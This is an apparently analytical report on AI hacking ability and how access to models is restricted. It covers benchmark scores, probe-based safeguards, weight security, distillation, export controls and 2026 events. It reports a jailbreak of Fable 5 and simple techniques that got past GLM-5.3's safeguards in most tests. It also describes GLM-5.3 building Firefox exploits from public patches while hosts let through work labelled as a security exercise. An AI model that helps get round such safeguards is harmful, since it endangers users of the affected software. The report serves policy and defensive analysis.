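### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.7 is easier to judge in one respect, because it has tested several of its models on the same tasks. The table combines scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, released in May, with those quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. All the scores are for models running without the safeguards that block dangerous requests.

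| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag challenges) | 96% | 96% | Dropped as too easy | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 83% |
| Firefox, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 71% |
| Firefox, at least partial exploit | 23% | 35% or 45% | 69% | 87% |
| ExploitBench (average milestones out of 16) | Not given | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |

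The CyberGym scores are the best evidence that the experiment had an effect. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was almost exactly on the trend line for earlier Claude models on Anthropic's index of general capability. If its cyber ability had improved at the same rate, its CyberGym score should have risen, but it fell by a point. A higher score was possible, since Opus 4.8 achieved one a few weeks later. Cybench provides little evidence either way, because Opus 4.6 had already solved nearly all of it.

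The Firefox results, by contrast, show Opus 4.7 getting further than Opus 4.6. The test gives half credit to a model that doesn't produce a working exploit but gains control of one of the processor's registers, small stores that hold the values a program is working on. Full exploits stayed very rare, at about two in 250 attempts for Opus 4.6 and three for Opus 4.7, but partial successes became more common. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives a partial success rate of 45.2% for Opus 4.7, roughly double that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's later document gives 35.2%, an increase of half, without explaining the difference. If the company was trying to hold back exploitation in particular, it did not prevent this improvement.

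A comparison with Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Claude model, gives some support to the idea that Opus 4.7 was unusually weak at exploitation. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of CyberGym's flaws and Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 65.2%, but the two were almost level on ExploitBench. When the test software prompted the models to keep working, Opus 4.7 averaged 3.66 milestones and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.17. Without those prompts, the averages were 3.46 and 3.37. A deliberate reduction could explain this, but Opus 4.6 was also much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and Anthropic is not known to have reduced that model's cyber ability.

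The far larger gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is poor evidence that Anthropic reduced Opus 4.7's cyber ability. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a step change in cyber ability, and Opus 4.6 was just as far behind it on full exploits.

Opus 4.8 closed part of the gap, producing full Firefox exploits about seven times as often as Opus 4.7. It did no better on Anthropic's hardest new test, in which a model must find an unknown flaw in up-to-date open-source software and begin to exploit it. Opus 4.8 made no progress on 61.5% of the targets, and Anthropic describes the two models as roughly equal. Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest level on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never reached that level. These uneven gains don't show whether Anthropic had stopped holding the ability back or whether general progress had outweighed its attempt to do so.

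It remains unknown how Anthropic reduced Opus 4.7's cyber ability. The company might have filtered the pretraining data, left out practice tasks, trained the model to do worse at hacking, or combined these. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which goes through the model's documentation section by section, describes the training as standard. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not connect them with cyber ability, and its sections on training and cyber don't mention a deliberate reduction.

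How Anthropic reduced the model's cyber ability would matter a great deal if the weights leaked. The seven-person team's results with Qwen models suggest that someone could fairly easily train the model on practice tasks it had missed. Filling a gap left by pretraining might take more work. Opus 4.7 is a hosted model, so nobody outside Anthropic can retrain it to find out.

### Safeguards on the server

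Anthropic's safeguards on the running model had a much bigger effect than anything it did during training. These safeguards use probes, small classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and flag dangerous work. By default, Anthropic blocks tasks that are almost always malicious, such as building a computer worm, and high-risk dual-use tasks, such as developing exploits. It allows dual-use tasks whose legitimate uses are more common, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Security professionals can apply for exemptions.

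With these safeguards on, Opus 4.7's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 78.8% to 1.0%. Neither model scored any points on the Firefox test. By comparison, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differed by one point on CyberGym.

These reductions are large, and Anthropic could measure them properly because it ran the same model with and without the safeguards. The same comparison is missing for data filtering, where a developer would have to repeat the training to undo the filter and couldn't simply switch it off like a probe.

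### Other disclosures

Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion weights, the day before Beam came out. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training after pretraining because of the considerations that come with open weights, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own risk framework. The announcement doesn't mention removing cyber data, but it leaves detailed results to a separate model card.

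Safety training of this kind is the protection most vulnerable to later changes to the model. Meta invites developers to tune Muse Spark Open further and says it runs on two desktop computers, where no company can monitor its use.

The table sets these three disclosures beside OpenAI's for gpt-oss-120b, which concentrated on biology but included the most thorough retraining test.

| Model | What the developer removed or held back | How much | How it tested the model | Still unknown |
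|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (open-weight) | Exploit collections, malware source and tradecraft, according to one section; another lists only general filters | Not given | 50 capture-the-flag challenges, plus tests by Irregular and Gray Swan | How it found the material, and at which stages of training it removed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (hosted) | Cyber ability relative to other abilities | No known figure | CyberGym, Cybench and Firefox exploits | The method, and whether the reduction would survive retraining |
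| Muse Spark Open (open-weight) | The announcement mentions added safety training, not removed data | Not applicable | Meta's own risk framework | Whether the pretraining data left out attack code |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | Part of several biology datasets | About half of each | Retraining for both hacking and biology | How the same model would have done with the full data |

### How a developer could measure the effect

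Training a second full-size Beam for comparison would be extremely expensive, but Reflection already had what it needed for a smaller comparison, because it tested changes to Beam's pretraining data on a series of smaller models before accepting them. For each change, it divided the computing an unchanged model would need to reach the same loss by the computing the changed model had used.

The company calls this result compute efficiency. It is the reciprocal of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown, so their slowdown of 30 for document filtering would be an efficiency of about 0.03. Reflection treats any change smaller than 5% as noise, so an effect close to the size of that slowdown would be obvious.

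The company used this method to look for changes that made Beam learn faster, and measured the loss on web pages and code. A developer that removes attack code could use it to test whether the filter slows learning of exploits, by measuring the loss on exploits that none of the models had seen. If efficiency fell sharply on exploits but stayed near 1 on ordinary code, the filter would be removing something specific to attacks. If both fell, it would be damaging general programming ability. If neither changed, the models would still be learning to predict exploits from the remaining code.

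## How the copying of weights can be restricted

It is unclear how much hacking ability the developers of Beam and Opus 4.7 removed, but restricting access doesn't depend on the answer.

A model's abilities can reach other people in four ways. The developer can publish the weights, a thief can steal them, a rival can train a new model on the original model's answers (distillation), or a customer can use the model through the developer's servers. Restricting one route does little to restrict the others.

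| Route | Restriction | Who has to act | Whom it stops | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Withholding the weights, or releasing them in stages or to vetted recipients | The developer, or a government with power over it | Anyone who can't train or steal a similar model | Someone else publishes a model that is about as good |
| Theft | Securing the computers, buildings and staff around the weights | The developer and its suppliers, with government help against the strongest states | Criminals and dishonest employees | A well-resourced state makes the theft a priority |
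| Distillation | Limiting and monitoring requests | The developer and companies that resell its service | Copiers who use few accounts | A copier spreads requests over many accounts |
| Hosted access | Checking users, blocking requests and closing accounts | The developer and companies that resell its service | Anonymous users and known offenders | Users share, sell or lose control of approved accounts |

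### Publishing weights in stages, in tiers or not at all

Withholding weights takes no special technique. It keeps the model away from nearly all novices and criminals, but this protection lasts only until another developer publishes a comparable model.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from mid-2025. Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined tests of general ability. The report notes that those tests don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but nobody had to show that before DeepSeek published it.

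A developer can also release a model in stages. It might start with a few security companies, then open the hosted model to all its customers, and publish the weights last. It can reverse every stage except publication. The early stages give defenders time to repair flaws and let the developer see how people misuse the model. The developer learns less about what someone could do with the weights, because hosted users can't retrain the model freely. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI investigated this by trying to train the model to hack.

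Some developers share weights only with vetted recipients, such as university laboratories. Each recipient then has to guard its own copy. If each of 50 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon leaked onto the public web.

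Licence terms are a weaker restriction. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it. A company that fears a lawsuit may comply with a licence, but an anonymous criminal has little reason to.

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed release with tiers, in which a developer may release more of a model as the evidence of its safety improves. They want institutes such as AISI to develop the thresholds and tests, because international standards bodies work too slowly. The evidence could be a safety case, a structured argument that uses test results to support precise claims about a system.

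To assess hacking risk, testers might retrain a new model to carry out attacks and compare it with the best model anyone can already download. If the new model did no better, its developer could publish the weights. If it did somewhat better, the developer could host it for the public with monitoring, and if it did much better, the developer could host it only for vetted defenders. This scheme would need developers in every major AI country to take part, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release weights.

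### What training code and settings add

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares stolen weights with stolen know-how, meaning the techniques and designs that make AI systems better or cheaper. Someone with the weights can run the model immediately, while a training method can be used for many later models, but only by someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. Publishing training code and settings alongside the weights therefore helps a novice little but could help a state or a large company a lot.

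Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of new methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing.

Techniques for improving a model after pretraining are the main exception, because many are cheap enough for small groups to use. A tested recipe for using practice tasks to teach a model to hack would help anyone who could download an open model and rent chips. Publishing such a recipe could increase cyber misuse more than publishing the code for pretraining.

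Know-how is also harder to guard than weights, because an important method may fit in a few sentences that an employee lets slip in casual conversation, while the weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole project. At the strictest levels of protection, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication.

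### Protecting weights from thieves

The standard reference on weight theft is a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 methods a thief might use, including exploiting software flaws, bribing staff, planting an employee and breaking into a building. A strong defence against one method doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, because the thief can choose the easiest one.

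RAND defines five security levels according to which attackers a system at each level could probably withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication | None specified |
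| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
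| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the large size of the weight files. A model as large as Beam takes up about a terabyte if each weight needs two bytes. Suppose its servers produce 50,000 tokens of text a second for all users together, at about four bytes each, or 0.2 megabytes a second. If the hardware allowed no more than that to leave the building, copying the weights would take about 58 days, even if the thief used the entire connection. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

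They disagreed even more about whether states could be stopped. Opinions ranged from SL3 measures being enough to stop every attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, gives a first set of detailed requirements for data centres at that level.

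Developers don't usually say which level they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, says this information isn't public and offers only an estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to attacks by states.

Under its May 2025 safety policy, Anthropic judged its "ASL-3" security by whether it strongly protected model weights against thieves who don't work for a state. A 2025 commentary, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states, but that it didn't seem on track to do so in time.

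Anthropic has since loosened the link between its security and its development plans. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. In February, Anthropic (2026) released a new version that separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to a summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now thinks it may be unable to meet the higher standards alone, and cites RAND's conclusion about SL5.

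Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. A separate RAND study of how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries finds that clear requirements, verification, enforcement and a capable regulator are all essential.

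### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still send a copier useful training data with every answer.

The copier learns more from each answer if the service also reveals how likely the model thought each possible next token was. Let q(x) be the original model's probability for token x, and p(x) the copy's. Training can then use the penalty

−Σ q(x) log p(x),

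which takes in every token the original considered. With text alone, the copier sees only the token the model chose, so the penalty is the −log p of ordinary pretraining. A developer can slow distillation by hiding the probabilities, but the text is still useful training data.

RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model. Its suggested defences include detecting suspicious prompts and limiting how many requests one account can make. A request limit stops a copier who has one account, but does much less against a copier with thousands of accounts, each of which may look like an ordinary customer's. Most of the experts RAND interviewed agreed at the time that it was very uncertain how well distillation attacks would work.

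Distillation can transfer hacking ability. Li and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen models for security work on the outputs of closed models. Safeguards that block exploit development should also keep some of the most dangerous examples out of the data used to copy a model, though they wouldn't prevent the copying of general coding and planning skills that hacking also needs.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competing models.

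Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. The US government regards it as the main reason they have caught up, according to an unnamed US official cited in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's earlier success at least partly to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models.

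None of these sources measures how good the Chinese models would be without distillation. If the US official is right, stricter limits on hosted models could delay the next capable open-weight release by months. If distillation is one factor among several, the same limits would still inconvenience American developers' customers but would delay the release by much less.

### Vetting the users of hosted models

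Hosting a model lets its developer give different users access to different abilities. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also limit advanced cyber abilities to users with special access and verification.

A check on an applicant can cover identity, employer and permission to test a specific system. Identity is the easiest to verify, but it is weak evidence of intent because criminals can also have valid passports. Proof of employment works for staff at a large security company but less well for independent researchers. Permission is the most relevant, but professional testers often change clients, and someone looking for flaws in open-source code on their own computer doesn't need anyone's permission.

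Even an accurate check makes errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and that the check catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It would admit 10 malicious users and turn away 495 legitimate ones. Making the check strict enough to catch the other 10 would probably exclude more legitimate users. The developer can accept some errors because it can still monitor approved users and close their accounts, but it would lose that ability if it gave them the weights.

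Vetting is also less effective if someone else later gains access to the account. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, on the day Glasswing launched, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The illegally resold accounts that Britain's NCSC has linked to recent attacks are a similar problem on a larger scale. In both cases the developer has to detect the unauthorised user, but it can then cut off access, which it could not do if someone had stolen the weights.

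### Why export controls lose their hold

An export control requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to share them with foreign nationals at home. It regulates the sender, which, while weights are private, is a company that the government can identify, inspect and fine. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

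Once a model's weights are published, anyone with a copy can pass it on from any country. To stop the copying, the government would have to find and stop all of these people, many outside its jurisdiction, and punishing the original developer wouldn't bring the copies back. A control applied before publication could prevent this, but the developer would have to check everyone who wanted the weights. That would destroy the core of open access, as an article in Just Security points out.

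In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American attempt to control model weights. It covered closed weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticises this exclusion because it left most open AI development outside the controls. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November.

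It is unclear whether providing access to a hosted model counts as an export. The question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from abroad.

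When someone uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the server and only the answer is sent out. That answer could arguably count as an export, at least when it contains controlled technical information, but Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that the debate has concentrated on chips and weights and largely neglected outputs. Rozenshtein, a law professor, objects that the June letter set no standard. Without one, other developers can't tell which of their models would need a licence.

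A licensing system for weights could also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

Chips are physical objects, so governments can control them more easily than files. The rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule also restricts exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The restriction could slow the training of future open-weight models, but it will do little to limit the use of models that are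 already public, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Some commentators doubt that controls on chips will achieve much either. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. According to an article in Lawfare, the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, and a model's popularity may reflect its price more than its ability.

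### What new laws would require before release

The US government has relied on agreements with individual companies to test models before release. The Guardian (2026) reported in May that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for cyber, biological and chemical risks before the public could use them.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to go further, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their other provisions differ:

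- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

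Control over open weights depends heavily on whether the developer must wait for permission or the government must step in to stop a release. Nobody can download the model while the developer waits for the regulator to decide. A government that has to step in must know about the release in advance and act before the upload. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (October 2026). People could have made thousands of copies by the time a court had heard such a case.

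The European Union already has binding rules for the largest models. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, even if it publishes the weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The Act also allows the European Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but recalling an open-weight model would remove only the official download.

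National laws have limited power over foreign models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that the United States should manage the risk from Chinese models as it would the risk from any other model, by requiring safety testing. This requirement could keep an unsafe model out of American cloud services and businesses, but it couldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing the weights or a criminal from downloading them.

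## What happened when access was cut off and when capable weights were published

During 2026 Anthropic withheld one model from the public, the US government made it withdraw two others, and Chinese companies published the weights of models that could do much of the same work. These events were not a controlled experiment, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, or if Zhipu AI had not released GLM-5.3.

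Events can still settle some questions. One recorded attack proves that such an attack is possible. A model can't have caused a trend that began before its release. A forecast of disaster within weeks is wrong if no disaster happens in that time. It is much harder to learn how large an effect was. Suppose recorded intrusions rise from 100 a month to 130 a month in the two months after a release. If they had already been growing by 10% a month, that trend alone would have brought them to 121. A new hosted model or a leaked exploit might account for the other 9.

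### The limited release in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from commercial release, giving access to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain that the company expected many other models to gain the same abilities and make damaging attacks much easier, and wanted to give defenders a head start. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic committed $100 million in free credits to the project and $4 million in donations.

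In May the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to extend access to its model to another 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lawfare cites. It had not objected to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities and a more open release. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. The April case therefore can't show clearly what happens when an ability is withheld from the world, because one company restricted its model while another sold a similar one with safeguards.

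### The June directive and GLM-5.2

Anthropic introduced two more models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, on June 9, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered its own foreign employees. Khawam explains that the order was legally a licence requirement for exporting the models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

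The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The company described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak.

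Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The explanation of why the department sent it comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in describing the jailbreak as minor.

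Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Foreign customers who had just lost access to Fable 5 could now download a capable Chinese model that no government could switch off.

But GLM-5.2 was less capable. CAISI found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February that had almost never turned the flaws it found in Firefox into working exploits. On the simulated network The Last Ones, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled. GLM-5.2 was cheaper, at $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models always solved.

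GLM-5.2 was a closer substitute for finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The directive therefore probably did deny both legitimate customers and criminals something they couldn't get elsewhere, mainly skill at exploitation. None of these accounts measures whether attacks fell while the models were off.

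In late June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action, warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies believe that nobody can now confine AI's cyber abilities to well-meaning users. The words he quotes don't go that far, though his reading fits the agencies' advice that organisations should prepare. He concludes that governments should put less effort into export bans and mandatory safeguards and more into improving the security of government and private systems.

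By Cody's account, the restriction lasted nearly three weeks, which puts its end around the start of July. As Rozenshtein objected, the letter set no standard for imposing the restriction, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the models had become safer or the government had reconsidered. A commentary from the time, mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, offers the hopeful reading that the government could act quickly on a possible risk and step back just as quickly once someone had dealt with it. The writer would prefer developers to widen access to a model gradually as key software becomes harder to attack, starting with Glasswing's members, then all security teams, and finally the public.

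The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide almost at once. It also shows that withdrawal is imprecise when the order depends on something the developer can't check, such as nationality.

### GLM-5.3 and the length of the head start

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and gave it first to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks later, it published the weights under a permissive licence. Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu presented the release as a challenge to Mythos and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

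Zhipu deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, rewarding it for finding flaws in practice tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model improved at this as planned. But its score on ExploitBench also more than doubled compared with GLM-5.2's, which the company says it had not intended. If Zhipu's account is right, practice at finding flaws can also teach a model to exploit them. A pretraining filter that removed exploits would not have removed those practice tasks.

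According to Baptista and Chen, the company also gave GLM-5.3 filters for dangerous requests, monitoring during tasks and refusal training. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models running with their own safeguards.

Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the measure. Fasano and colleagues say that both can build complete exploits without human help. They had expected this ability to spread, and they think it has with GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting unrestricted releases as dangerous, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own September 17 assessment.

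Irregular's results are more modest. The company tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attack scenarios based on real incidents, and Pogorelec reports that the model completed three of them at least once each. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it had first seen this kind of progress in a hosted model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

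The estimated lag varies with the test and the hosted model used for comparison.

| Open-weight model | Comparable hosted model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | About 4 months | AISI's narrow tasks, CAISI's evaluations |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | AISI's simulated networks |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Mythos Preview (April) | 4 to 5 months | Anthropic's comparison of what both can do |
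| GLM-5.3 (August) | The best hosted models of the time | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | AISI's narrow tasks |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six or seven months before August is January or February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist, so by that measure GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with it. AISI warns that its network results are weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also says that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them.

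All of these figures fall between four and seven months, which is a short time for repairing software. Mythos Preview preceded the weights of GLM-5.3 by about 143 days. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day of that period, the maker takes 90 days to repair it, and users take another 60 to install the update. The flaw is still open on many machines when the weights appear. Finding a flaw in the third month helps defenders much less. Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which indicates how many repairs became possible. The number of repairs completed before the weights appeared would be a better measure of the restriction's benefit.

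### Turning published fixes into attacks

Publishing a fix for a flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use this gap to attack Firefox, and *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results.

Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships the version containing them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements, as KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains. For each version, the researchers gave the model a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. It succeeded if it built a web page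 that took a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack on each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

The $1,000 figure leaves out much of the cost. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker could probably spend less but would still have to do some of that work. The six successes are also not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a published fix with one separate, previously undisclosed flaw. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released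 on October 27, so future attacks should be harder.

That second flaw also makes the result more worrying because Firefox's protections stopped the first stage of an attack from reaching the file, so the model had to work out what was blocking it and find further stages to add. Opus 4.6 had been very weak at this kind of sustained exploitation early in the year.

Researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Zhipu itself, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work. They had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could make the same claim. An open-weight model can have many hosts, so a user refused by one can try another or rent chips and run the weights privately.

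The study was a controlled demonstration with no real victims, and an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shortening the time between a fix and its release. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow if an attack takes less than two days to build. Neither removing attack code from training data nor restricting the copying of weights helps much here, because a coding model has to learn from patches and the weights are already public.

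### Black October

On October 21 and 22, companies and open-source projects announced so many serious flaws and break-ins that people began to call it "Black October". Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a newsletter, lists more than a dozen affected products and companies. The list includes both reports of flaws and actual attacks.

| Event | What is known to have happened | Known role of AI |
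|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Disclosure of two flaws, then attacks before the repair was out | Researchers found the flaws with hosted models |
| GitLab | Disclosure, then at least one attempted attack | None reported |
| eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for websites' identities | A researcher showed that its secret keys were trivially weak | The researcher says Claude broke them in one request |
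| LiteLLM | Someone slipped a password stealer into a new version | None reported |
| Zeabur | Compromise of 321,810 accounts | None reported |
| ConnectWise | Break-in that Microsoft attributes to a group aligned with China | The group used an open hacking framework; the summary names no model |

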